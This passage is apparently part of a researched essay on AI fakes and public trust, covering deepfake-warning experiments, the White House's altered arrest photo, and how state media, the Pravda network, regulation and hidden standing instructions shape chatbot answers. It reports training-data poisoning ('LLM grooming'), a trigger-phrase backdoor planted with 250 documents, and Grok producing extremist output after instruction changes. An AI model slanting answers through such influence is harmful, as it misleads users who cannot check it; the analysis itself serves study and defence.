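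The share of fakes varies by source, so different rows of the table apply to different clips. The share might be 1% among clips from a careful broadcaster and 50% among clips about a war from anonymous accounts. The viewer should then be 99% sure that a realistic clip from the broadcaster is genuine, and 64% sure of an equally realistic one from a stranger. When fakes were rare everywhere, it hardly mattered who had posted a clip, but knowing that a clip came from the broadcaster becomes more useful as strangers post more fakes.

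The minister's denial should change these figures very little, because she would deny a fake recording and would probably also deny a genuine one that put her job at risk. Voters would learn more from evidence that an innocent minister could produce more easily than a guilty one, such as proof that she was somewhere else at the time.

### Rejecting falsehoods and rejecting everything

Reasonable doubt varies with the evidence. Psychologists measure the ability to tell true items from false ones, called truth discrimination, separately from a general tendency to believe or doubt.

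Suppose a reader judges 100 true stories and 100 false ones, and believes 70 of the true ones and 40 of the false ones. After watching a frightening programme about deepfakes, she believes 60 and 30. A researcher who counted only the falsehoods would conclude that the programme had helped. But she also rejects ten more true stories than before. The usual measure of discrimination, called d′, has not changed:

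Before: z(0.70) − z(0.40) ≈ 0.78

After: z(0.60) − z(0.30) ≈ 0.78

Here z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A d′ of zero means someone cannot tell true from false at all. A lesson that left her believing 70% of the true stories but only 20% of the false ones would have raised her d′ to about 1.37.

Most news is true, so a reader who becomes more doubtful of all news loses more than she gains. If 950 of every 1,000 stories she reads are true, rejecting an extra tenth of both the true and the false stories means she rejects 95 more true stories and 5 more false ones.

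In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) tested whether learning about generative AI makes people doubt what is true. In November 2023, they randomly assigned 897 Canadian adults to three groups. One group watched a two-minute video about how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney could produce a fake news story in which a court convicts Vladimir Putin of war crimes. Another watched a video about using the same tools to make art. The third group saw no video. Everyone then looked at eight headlines with pictures, half genuine and half AI-generated, and said whether each event had happened.

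People who saw the video about disinformation called more of the news false than people who saw no video. Their odds of calling a story false were 1.16 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to about 54%. The increase applied to genuine news as well as fakes, and they got no better at telling the two apart. Most of them said the video had scared them and that they no longer knew what to believe. The art video had a smaller effect that could have been chance, but the difference between the two videos' effects was not statistically significant.

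The result is a warning only about lessons like these two videos, which gave no tips for spotting fakes. The news items also seem to have been very hard to tell apart. Average discrimination across all three groups was only 0.15, barely better than guessing, so even a good lesson might not have raised it much. Tulin and colleagues also measured overall bias separately and found no significant difference between the groups, so the evidence for greater doubt is weaker than the evidence that people learned nothing useful.

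Other research suggests the problem is not confined to AI. *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?*, a 2023 experiment with 1,305 people, examined how warnings about misinformation can make accurate news less credible. Tulin and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which people were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. If so, many people could improve their judgment more by believing more true reports than by becoming more suspicious.

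### What worried readers did next

A field experiment at the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large and respected German newspaper, provides the best evidence of what people do when they want to find something out, which survey answers about trust do not reveal. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, report that 17,199 people, nearly all of them subscribers, took one of two quizzes in February and March 2025. The experimental group looked at three pairs of pictures and tried to say which were AI-generated. The control group saw similar pictures, all real, and tried to say where they were taken.

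People who took the AI quiz got 28% of its questions right, compared with 88% for the other quiz. Afterwards they were more worried about disinformation than the control group, by about 0.3 standard deviations. They also trusted every source the researchers asked about slightly less, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself, by an average of about 0.05 standard deviations. The 2025 working paper by Campante and colleagues had put the fall at 0.1, which is also small. On a scale that ends at 3, trust in the newspaper fell from about 2.91 to 2.89.

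But these readers went on to use the newspaper more. In the three days after the quiz, their daily visits to its website rose by 2.5% relative to the control group. This effect faded within a couple of weeks, but a difference in subscriptions lasted longer. After five months, roughly 29 in every 1,000 subscribers who had taken the AI quiz had left, compared with 41 in every 1,000 of the others.

Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which readers want accurate information and generative AI makes every source less reliable. A good newspaper can check pictures, so its reliability falls less than its competitors' does. Readers trust it a little less than before but have more reason to choose it. The same would be true of the viewer in the earlier example if the share of fake clips rose from 1% to 2% for the broadcaster and from 10% to 50% for strangers.

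The experiment has limits. Nearly everyone in it already paid for the newspaper and rated their trust in it near the top of the scale. The newspaper had a commercial interest in the result, and one of the researchers works there. Light readers did not visit more often, so the quiz seems to have strengthened an existing habit rather than brought in a new audience. Because the quiz came from the newspaper, it may also have reminded readers that its journalists know how to check pictures, and a warning from someone else might not have helped the newspaper.

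The increase in worry seems to have been temporary, as a follow-up survey of a different sample in February 2026 found no lasting effect on concern or trust. The researchers have also run a larger trial, registered as *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), with about 150,000 of the newspaper's subscribers. The trial includes a lesson on how to recognise deepfake videos, so it could show whether readers still turn to a newspaper after learning to spot some fakes themselves.

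### The effects of alarm

Most people hear about deepfakes from journalists and politicians. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024), in *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, tested how the tone of reports about disinformation affects readers. In May 2022, they assigned 1,790 Americans to read an alarming article about disinformation, a balanced one, or nothing. The balanced article cited the same research as the alarming one but added studies showing that online disinformation has limited reach and effects.

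On a seven-point scale, the alarming article raised people's sense of the threat by 0.17 points, while the balanced one lowered it by 0.81. The alarming article probably had a smaller effect because people were already worried: those who read nothing rated the threat at 5.6 on average. The alarming article also reduced satisfaction with American democracy by 0.19 points and raised support for restricting online speech by the same amount, while the balanced article changed neither. These two effects only just reached statistical significance.

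The alarming article did not make people less willing to accept election results, less supportive of open debate or less attached to democracy as a system. These attitudes would be the most likely to weaken if warnings about falsehood made people cynical. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expect the small effects to add up as people read more warnings, which is plausible but untested. The German follow-up suggests that such effects might fade instead.

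The experiment covered disinformation in general and took place before most people had used generative AI. A balanced article written today would have to describe many more fakes. Lower concern is also not always better, because a person could underestimate a real threat. One survey question was whether the government should restrict false information online even if this limited what people could publish or read. The result about speech is more troubling because, if fear of falsehood makes people more willing to agree, a government could gain power over public language without deceiving anyone.

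### Cynicism or a trusted newspaper?

None of these experiments recreates the conditions in which Arendt expected cynicism, where a regime lies for years and people have no other source of information. An experiment with a two-minute video cannot measure the effect of a decade of fakes. The Canadian results look a little like the beginning of what she described, since people rejected true news along with false, but the effect was slight and the researchers measured it only once.

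Her cynics, who believed nothing, would have no reason to keep paying for a newspaper, but the German readers were more likely to stay. Schiff and colleagues likewise found that a politician's false claim of misinformation did not reduce general trust in the media, compared with saying nothing. So far, the evidence gives more support to the idea that fakes make trusted sources more valuable than to the idea that they destroy trust altogether.

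That is much less comforting for people who have no source they trust. In the American experiments, only 23% to 33% of people who saw no denial said they trusted the media. Schiff and colleagues suggest that people who don't trust the media may find politicians comparatively reliable, which could be why the excuse worked so widely. A subscriber who doubts a recording of the health minister can check whether her newspaper has authenticated it, but someone who trusts no newspaper may have only the minister's word. The minister therefore gains more from discrediting the newspaper than from fake recordings.

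## What happens when governments publish AI fakes?

Most of the fakes described so far came from people with no power to arrest anyone. When a government publishes a fake about someone it is prosecuting, the publisher also has coercive power over that person. This happened in Minnesota in January 2026.

### The arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong

On Sunday 18 January, about 40 people entered Cities Church in St Paul during a service. One of the church's pastors was a senior official of the federal agency Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). An ICE officer had shot Renee Good dead in Minneapolis 11 days earlier. The Department of Justice's *United States vs. Levy-Armstrong et al* describes a "takeover-style attack" that made worshippers flee in fear. The activists say they protested peacefully.

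Federal agents arrested three of them the following Thursday, including Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer. Kristi Noem, the Secretary of Homeland Security, posted a photograph on X of an agent leading her away in handcuffs. She looked composed. About half an hour later the White House posted what seemed to be the same photograph, except that she was sobbing. According to The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI*, the text on it called her a "far-left agitator" and accused her of "orchestrating church riots". The digital rights group EFF points out that the alteration also darkened her skin. The president's press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, reposted the altered photograph, according to Blavity.

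The picture had no label or watermark, and NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* notes that the change was apparent only to someone who compared it with the other version. Noem had posted that version, so the comparison was easy to make. *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images* (Brook and Raza, 2026) reports that Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was present, said she had not cried, and that Levy Armstrong released her own video of the arrest on Friday.

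Detection software was less reliable than the comparison. Google's image tools leave an invisible mark called SynthID in the pictures they make or edit, and Google offers a detector for it. When The Intercept first ran the White House picture through the detector, the result showed that Google's AI had altered the image. Later tests, done at Google's request, gave inconsistent results, and one classed the crying image as authentic. Google said it was trying to understand the discrepancy but did not explain it.

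Even if it worked perfectly, Google's detector could show only whether Google's tools had left a mark. *The New York Times*, whose findings EFF summarises, used a different detector, whose results indicated that Noem's version was real and that the White House's had signs of manipulation. The newspaper also made near-copies of the crying image by giving Noem's photograph to Google's Gemini and to Grok, so the White House could have used either of these tools or another one. Comparing the two photographs shows that the crying was faked, whichever tool was used. But if Noem had posted nothing, a member of the public who relied on Google's detector might have concluded that Levy Armstrong really did cry.

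### What the picture did to the prosecution

Two defence lawyers who spoke to The Intercept disagreed about how much the image mattered. Jeffrey Lichtman thought it could prejudice the case, since some people would take her tears as a sign of guilt. He said he would use the image as evidence of a political prosecution. Ron Kuby did not expect it to lead to a dismissal or any serious penalty for the government, and said the real outrage was turning a simple case of disorderly conduct into a federal one. According to Martucci in *Experts*, other legal experts thought the White House might have damaged its own case. Federal courts generally restrict what prosecutors may say in public about a pending case, because potential jurors may hear it.

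The record so far shows little benefit to the government from the picture. A magistrate had ordered the release of the arrested activists, and filings in *United States v. Levy-Armstrong et al*, a case tracker run by the defence lawyers' association NACDL, show that another judge rejected the government's appeal on 23 January, the day after the White House post. Levy Armstrong's lawyers soon cited the image as part of the government's "nakedly obvious bad faith" in a request to lift restrictions on her travel, quoted in Raw Story's *White House shamed in court for using deep fake*. The lawyers suggested that such conduct might explain why the court had placed no similar restrictions on defendants released a week later.

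The prosecution nevertheless grew to 39 defendants with a new indictment in February. Prosecutors then dropped the case against one, and the other 38 pleaded not guilty. On 31 August defendants jointly asked the court to dismiss the charges as vindictive and selective. MPR News' *Cities Church defendants head to court to challenge charges* (2026) reports that the government opposed the motion, which was one of more than 60 still pending when hearings began in early November. If the case reaches trial, lawyers can ask potential jurors whether they have seen the picture, though some may remember a crying woman but not where they saw her.

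Ordinary false statements seem to have helped the prosecution more than the AI image did. One defendant, Georgia Fort, is a journalist who livestreamed the protest. According to *Georgia Ellyse Fort's Motion to Dismiss Superseding Indictment for Vindictive Prosecution* (2026), a federal agent swore in at least 15 search warrant applications that she had chanted with the protesters. Video showed that she hadn't, and prosecutors eventually conceded this, as Nesterak (2026) reports in *Journalist Georgia Fort, who filmed ICE protest in church, seeks dismissal*. A judge then agreed to review the secret grand jury transcripts.

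A false affidavit can lead more directly to coercion than a false picture, because a judge who believes it may authorise agents to seize someone's property. The false affidavit also took longer to correct. The agent made the first of these statements in January and the government's admission came in June, whereas anyone who followed both accounts could have spotted the altered photograph within the hour.

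Levy Armstrong's own words are also disputed, though this dispute doesn't involve AI. The indictment quotes her as saying "The time for judgment has come", which the government treats as a threat. According to Burris, in *Prosecution of church protesters hits snag over anti-Christian allegations*, a pastor told the grand jury that she had actually said judgment "begins in the House of God", which he recognised as a quotation from the Bible. Her lawyers say she denies making the remark at all.

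### "The memes will continue"

The White House did not claim that the crying picture was real. Kaelan Dorr, its deputy communications director, answered critics on X by accusing them of defending criminals. "Enforcement of the law will continue," he wrote. "The memes will continue." A spokesperson told NOTUS that the account often posted memes to communicate its message effectively.

This defence has some merit. The account had posted many AI cartoons before, which followers would have recognised as jokes. A cabinet secretary had also already published the original picture, which a competent forger would have prevented. Nobody outside the White House has established who altered the picture or why, and it may have been mockery made in a hurry.

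But a joke about an altered photograph works only for people who know it was altered. In *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’* (Huamani, 2026), the information scientist David Rand said that the purpose of this image seemed "much more ambiguous" than that of the earlier cartoons, and that calling it a meme was presumably meant to shield the White House from criticism. Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant who generally praised the White House's social media team, said that people who spend their lives online would recognise a meme at once. He added that grandparents might not, but that they would ask their children or grandchildren about it because it looked real. Henry was explaining why such posts spread, but his explanation implies that some viewers would take the picture for a real photograph, at least at first.

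Satirists don't label their work either, and a label can spoil a joke, but their readers can usually tell from the source that it isn't news. The White House account also carries official announcements, so on the day of an arrest its followers had good reason to expect a real picture of it. The words on the image also made serious accusations, and Dorr did not say that those were a joke.

Calling the picture a meme answers, at most, the charge of deception. It doesn't answer the complaint that the government was humiliating someone it had just arrested, because a picture can humiliate someone without fooling anyone. The White House did much the same without fabricating an expression when agents arrested the former CNN presenter Don Lemon. It posted his picture with the words "When life gives you lemons…". *Don Lemon’s Motion to Dismiss the Superseding Indictment for Vindictive Prosecution*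 cites this post as evidence that the government wanted to punish him. The pun couldn't have misled readers about the arrest, but it could have shown them how the government treats people it dislikes.

Dorr's reply may have had a similar effect. By mentioning memes and law enforcement together, he told critics that exposing the fake would change nothing, much as a ruler may show strength through propaganda that few people believe. Levy Armstrong could do little about the image itself. NOTUS reports that the federal Take It Down Act covers only intimate pictures and no federal law regulates altered images of people in general.

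### A prison gate, a front page and a gravestone

The clearest case of a fake accompanying military force comes from Israel's war with Iran in June 2025. On 23 June, Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. A video soon appeared that looked like security-camera footage of an explosion blowing open the prison gate. Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, shared it, and several news organisations used it before forensic experts judged it was probably AI-generated.

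In October 2025 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, traced the video to a network of more than 50 fake accounts on X. One account posted it while the bombing was apparently still going on, and the network then urged people in Tehran to go to the prison and free the inmates. Citizen Lab thought an Israeli agency or a contractor working for one most likely ran the network, but could not prove it. Sa'ar may have believed the video was real.

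Unlike the crying picture, this video makes no sense as a joke. Its inaccuracy mattered, even if a fact-checker might call it narrow because the strike was real. The video showed an attack on a gate, whereas the bombing killed about 80 people, including prisoners, staff and visiting relatives. Israel did not need the video to drop the bombs, but the video made the attack look like a liberation, which did not help relatives who wanted someone held accountable for the deaths. Journalists raised doubts about the footage within days, but Citizen Lab's account of who was behind it came more than three months after the ceasefire.

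Days after Pakistan's brief conflict with India in May 2025, its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Senate that Britain's *Daily Telegraph* had called the Pakistan Air Force the undisputed king of the skies. He was apparently relying on a fabricated front page circulating online, which somebody else may have made. It was full of the kind of spelling mistakes that image generators then made, and the Pakistani newspaper *Dawn* exposed it. The harm was small, since the fake concerned only what foreigners thought of the air force. But Dar gave false information about a military campaign to a body that is supposed to check the government, as American officials did over the Gulf of Tonkin. He probably expected senators to believe him, and he may well have been fooled himself rather than dishonest.

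The fake obituary and gravestone that Chinese operators circulated for the dissident Jie Lijian are closer to the American case in one respect. Jie knew he was alive, so a picture of his grave could frighten him without deceiving him, whether it was made with AI or an ordinary image editor. Friends who believed the obituary might also have stopped trying to contact him. The operators worked in secret and far from any court where Jie could take action against them.

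### Whether the fakes added to the coercion

In Minnesota, the arrest came before the picture, and Israel and Pakistan did not need AI to use their aircraft. These cases are therefore poor evidence that falsehood gives rulers coercive power they would otherwise lack, but better evidence that officials who already have such power will use fakes, or repeat them carelessly, when describing how they used it. This fits the earlier finding that the destruction of shared facts mostly follows arbitrary power and then helps to preserve it. Hungary's ruling party shared a fake video of its main opponent but still had to face an election, which it lost.

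Each victim's ability to contest the fake depended mainly on records that its publisher did not control. Levy Armstrong had her own video, a lawyer who had watched the arrest, a careless post by another part of the government, and a court that had already refused to detain her. Anyone who doubted the Pakistani front page could look up the real newspaper. EFF concludes that people need a firmly protected right to record the police. If agents had arrested Levy Armstrong alone in a room where only they had a camera, her denial that she had cried would have been almost worthless against an official photograph. A government could also fake a picture of a prisoner confessing or reaching for a weapon, which would matter far more than faked tears.

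As with election fakes, nobody can know what would have happened without the crying picture. The known cases are also a misleading sample, because any official fake that nobody detected would be missing from it. Researchers could test part of the question by giving mock jurors the same evidence, showing some the original photograph and others the altered version, and comparing their verdicts. They could also tell half of those shown the altered version that it was fake, to find out whether a correction removes the prejudice. The experiment would not measure whether the picture made other people in Minnesota less willing to join the next protest, and it would be hard to separate any such effect from the effect of 38 federal prosecutions.

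## Who can influence what chatbots say is true?

The White House's altered photograph had a known publisher, and anyone who found Noem's version could compare the two. A slanted chatbot answer is harder to check. Suppose a voter asks a chatbot whether the health minister hid the true waiting list, and it replies that officials have found no problem. The reply may summarize the evidence fairly, but a government or the chatbot's owner could have shaped it in any of five ways.

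| Route | How it could change the answer | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model learns from text that rarely criticises the minister | Anyone who controls or floods a large body of text |
| Retrieval | The chatbot searches the web and finds mostly official pages | Anyone whose pages search tools find |
| Later training | The developer rewards answers that favour the minister | The developer |
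| Standing instructions | Text that users normally don't see tells the model how to treat the subject | The company that runs the chatbot |
| Law | The company changes any of the above to stay legal or win contracts | Governments |

Later training, standing instructions and law all influence a chatbot through the company that develops it. But a government that controls its country's press can affect training data and search results without contacting any AI developer, and perhaps without meaning to.

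### State media in the training data

Waight, Yang and colleagues published six studies of this influence in *Nature* in May 2026, under the title *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*. They concentrated on China, where state writing is easy to recognise because the Publicity Department gives newspapers scripts to print. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses*, they gathered 530,694 newspaper articles that followed such scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a study app linked to the Communist Party.

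Waight and colleagues first looked for this writing in CulturaX, a public dataset of web text that developers use for training. They found matching passages in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was 24%.

Reports of the paper often repeat that 3.1 million is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. This comparison is less striking than it sounds, because it implies that CulturaX contains only about 76,000 pages from Chinese Wikipedia, which has more than a million articles. Developers also often add Wikipedia to their training data separately. The 24% is more worrying, because a model's answers about Chinese leaders probably depend more on documents about those leaders than on documents about other subjects.

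AI companies keep their training data secret, so the researchers looked for indirect evidence that commercial models had been trained on text from state media. They gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first half of distinctive state media phrases. The models completed between 3% and 10% of them, at least as often as phrases from ordinary Chinese web text. The training data very likely included the state media wording, though not necessarily from an official site. In Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), co-author Brandon Stewart explains that official phrases spread through apps, reposts and ordinary web pages until they look like part of the general background.

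To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers used Llama 2, an open model from Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese state media. They trained copies of it further on scripted news, other state news or general Chinese web text. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer about China's leaders and institutions than the original did in nearly 80% of comparisons. Other state news had a smaller effect, and general web text had the smallest. Asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while a copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democratic country.

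This experiment provides causal evidence that state text can change a model's answers, but it doesn't measure how much such text has changed ChatGPT's. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers advise caution because recently added documents influence a model more than older ones. A model trained on little Chinese text was also presumably easier to influence.

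Two audits then compared commercial models' answers in Chinese and English. Nine people who did not know which answer was which judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to the Chinese government in 75.3% of comparisons. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that the figure was 88.2% for Claude Opus and 84% for GPT-4o in tests that used AI judges. On subjects other than China, the human judges found no meaningful difference between the languages, so GPT-3.5 was not simply more polite in Chinese. But the audits could not isolate state media as the cause, because many Chinese people write patriotic posts of their own accord and others censor themselves.

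The last study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. *Cross-National Audit*, part of the study's companion website, describes about 135 political questions per country, asked in English and in the national language. Another model then judged which answer was more favourable to the leaders and institutions the question concerned. The less free a country's press, the more often the national-language answer was more favourable. In countries with a free press, the answers differed little, and sometimes the English one was slightly more favourable.

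This result is only correlational. Foreign critics may write most of the English text about Turkmenistan but not about Norway, and that alone would produce part of the pattern. A more favourable answer may also be true. Still, one would expect this pattern if the mechanism in the Llama experiment operated generally, and it is hard to think of another explanation for all six studies.

Companies had retired most of the models in the paper by the time *Nature* published it, so the researchers repeated their work on newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and recent models from DeepSeek and xAI, Grok's developer. They found the same patterns. The repeat of the national comparison left out questions that a model refused to answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%, so the newer figures miss much of any censorship that takes the form of refusals. The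 newer models also completed more of the state media phrases, perhaps partly because only they were instructed to continue the text without comment, a change in method described in *Memorization Evidence*.

The researchers have no evidence that any government set out to influence chatbots in this way. Chinese officials were presumably writing for Chinese readers. Now that the effect is public, governments have a reason to produce it deliberately.

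### Which pages are free to read

Independent news organisations have made their work harder for AI developers to collect. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles in 114 languages from FineWeb, another public training dataset. They counted both government-controlled outlets, such as Russia's RT, and independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, as state media. The government-controlled outlets' share of the English articles rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. It rose sharply after mid-2024, mainly because independent publishers blocked web crawlers, the programs that collect pages.

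The 93% is easy to misread. State media of both kinds made up only 0.36% of English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025, so the controlled outlets' share of everything barely changed:

2013: 0.39 × 0.36% ≈ 0.14%

2025: 0.93 × 0.19% ≈ 0.18%

Li and colleagues also applied 2025 labels to every year. The parent agency of Voice of America was labelled independent until 2025 and is now labelled controlled, so millions of its older pages were reclassified. With 2022 labels, the rise is from 33% to 82%. The main change is that models have fewer public broadcasters to learn from, not that propaganda has filled the English web.

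Smaller languages are more exposed to state media, which supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in the dataset and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones, but just 0.2% of the Chinese ones. These pages may not all favour the local rulers, since the American-funded Radio Free Asia, which has long published Uyghur news critical of Beijing, now counts as controlled too. The Chinese share is much lower than the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found, probably in part because Li and colleagues counted only pages on state outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues also counted copies elsewhere.

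Chatbots can also retrieve the same articles when answering questions. Li and colleagues gave four models state media articles to read, then asked them in several languages which country each of 251 disputed territories belonged to. The articles made the models' English answers agree less with Wikipedia in eight of 16 tests and more in two. Agreement with Wikipedia is an imperfect measure of accuracy when ownership is disputed. A clearer result is that the models' answers differed more across languages after they read a country's English-language articles, which it publishes mainly for foreigners, than after they read its articles in its own language. The models were fairly old, and the researchers have not yet repeated the test on recent ones.

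*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) examined which outlets AI systems cite when real users ask questions. When people asked in their country's own language, the systems cited that country's state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same share of web traffic. State outlets received about as many citations as their traffic would predict (1.01 times), while commercial outlets received far fewer (0.61 times). The gap therefore seems to come more from low citation of commercial news than from high citation of state news. Paywalls and blocked crawlers might explain this, though Carragher did not test it.

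The finding is based on 2,961 citations in 16 countries, and Russia and China account for most of it. There was no significant tilt in a test that gave every country equal weight, or in a larger dataset of questions in English. Carragher warns that statistical claims from the multilingual data are hard to defend and treats the results as hypotheses for further work.

### The Pravda network

Russia may already be trying to influence chatbots. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The sites copy material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, says in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) that the network appeared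 to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers, a tactic it called "LLM grooming". In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, got a very different result a month later. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions about Kremlin claims, repeating each one in Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Of these, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Four answers (1%) cited a Pravda site in support of a false claim. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting answers even when they flagged a claim as disinformation.

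The chatbots cited Pravda sites only in response to narrow questions, such as ones about supposed biological laboratories in Armenia, and never when asked about well-known claims that journalists had debunked. Alyukov and colleagues attribute this to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, so a search returns whatever exists. They argue that successful grooming would have produced Pravda citations across all kinds of questions.

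That inference is not quite sound, because a propagandist who wanted to influence chatbots would do best to write about topics nobody else covers. Grooming and data voids can therefore be two descriptions of the same event, and Lawfare likewise argues that both are at work. The study is much better evidence about the size of the effect, which was small in ordinary use, than about what the network's operators intended.

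It also tested chatbots that could search the web, so it doesn't show whether Pravda articles affect training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for the articles in Common Crawl, the public web archive used to build many training datasets. The archive held 37 of the network's English articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. A single monthly crawl contains roughly two billion pages, so the articles could matter only on subjects that few other pages cover.

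Nobody has yet shown that they do. DFRLab tested a version of Llama 3.1 whose training data ended in December 2023, before most of the articles existed. The model could reproduce a January 2023 RT article about American laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. But it could not reproduce material from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. It also could not reproduce some pages from a Chinese operation, because their text appeared only after a browser ran a script and Common Crawl had saved them empty.

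DFRLab cites research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to make a large model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Changing what a model says about Ukraine is probably much harder, because the false documents have to outweigh accurate ones.

Developers can remove propaganda before training, but they then have to decide what to remove. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde blocked websites that spread Russian propaganda, many of which the EU bans. Tilde still found anti-Ukrainian material in what remained, so it sorted the Russian documents by topic and deleted the groups about geopolitics, history, war and LGBT issues, about 5% of the total. This must have also removed some work by independent Russian journalists and historians.

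### Rules, contracts and hidden instructions

China's government influences chatbots through regulation as well as training data. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, generative AI must uphold "core socialist values" and must not harm the nation's image. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) explains that a company whose service could affect public opinion must pass a security assessment before release. Inspectors then check how models answer political questions.

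Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer about 60% of them, DeepSeek 36% and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%. No model from outside China refused more than 3%. Some answers were worse than refusals because they were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom the Chinese government imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

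The law is the most likely explanation for most of the Chinese models' refusals. These models refused far fewer questions on less sensitive subjects, and switching from Chinese to English made much less difference than switching from a Chinese developer to a foreign one. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model from before the rules, refused only 10%. But the study is observational, and in principle the refusals might come from training data. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes how hard it is to separate a model's language from its place of origin.

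Laws may also affect chatbots' answers in places where those laws do not apply. Osmonbekov describes a test in which the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, sent requests from Australia asking ten commercial models for political criticism of various governments. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict political speech and 14% of requests about freer ones. Claude Sonnet 4 produced every flyer the testers wanted against Donald Trump and King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping or the king of Thailand. Gemini 3 Pro referred to laws against such criticism in nearly all of its refusals about Thailand's king, although Thai law did not apply to a user in Australia.

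In the United States, President Trump's July 2025 order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Private customers can still buy any model. A company can meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing its model's instructions and evaluations, and may have to pay to replace a model that breaks the terms. Truthfulness and neutrality are reasonable requirements for a government supplier, and the order cites real failures, such as an image generator that changed the race of historical figures. But the only ideology it names as a threat is diversity, equity and inclusion, which the president opposes. Officials will also judge compliance, so a company that wants contracts has a reason to avoid answers they might dislike. If it sells the same model to everyone, its other customers' answers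 will be affected too.

A chatbot's owner can act faster than any government, as changes to Grok's standing instructions have shown. In February 2025 users found a line telling Grok to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added the line without asking permission, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change and began publishing the instructions. In July the company told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI deleted the line and apologised.

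People noticed these changes because the results were absurd. They would probably have missed an instruction to describe the minister's waiting list a little more kindly. Published instructions help, but outsiders cannot easily confirm that they are complete or learn anything from them about later training. For example, a list of instructions would not have explained why GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote conspiracy theories while its competitors complied.

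### Who can contest a chatbot's answer?

China's control over its chatbots is largely arbitrary in Pettit's sense, because users can hardly contest or check it. The rules are public, but "harming the nation's image" can mean almost anything, and users cannot vote out the officials who decide or sue them with much hope of success. The American order is less arbitrary, because companies can challenge a decision in court or forgo the contract, and Congress can change the law. Users have less protection than companies, since they may never learn that a company softened an answer to please an agency.

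Chinese newspapers influence foreign chatbots by accident, which hardly counts as arbitrary power because nobody is using that influence at will. It would begin to count if officials started writing text for web crawlers to collect, though developers could still filter that text out.

Owners are the most difficult case, and Leo XIV's encyclical warns about the power of those who control AI. An owner who can change a chatbot's instructions at any time has power over its users even without doing so, like the gentle president who closed the courts. But a Grok user can switch to a rival chatbot in seconds, which is much easier than leaving a country.

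Competition is a good check on this kind of tampering because rivals are unlikely to tamper in the same way. In the Oversight Board's test, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests, so a user whom Claude turned down could ask either of them instead. Competition works less well when a chatbot slants its answer rather than refusing, because a user who suspects nothing has no reason to ask a second chatbot.

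It is also a weak check on influences that all the companies share. They train their models on much the same web text, and the tilt in favour of governments with unfree media appeared in models from several competing developers. Carragher found that AI systems cite similar outlets, with a typical correlation of 0.65 between two systems' rankings. A shared tendency to cite popular sites would by itself produce a correlation of about 0.26. A voter who checks one chatbot against another may therefore get two answers that draw on the same few newspapers.

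Competition among chatbots helps only people who can reach the competitors. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, so a student in Beijing who reads that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist cannot easily ask a foreign model who he was.

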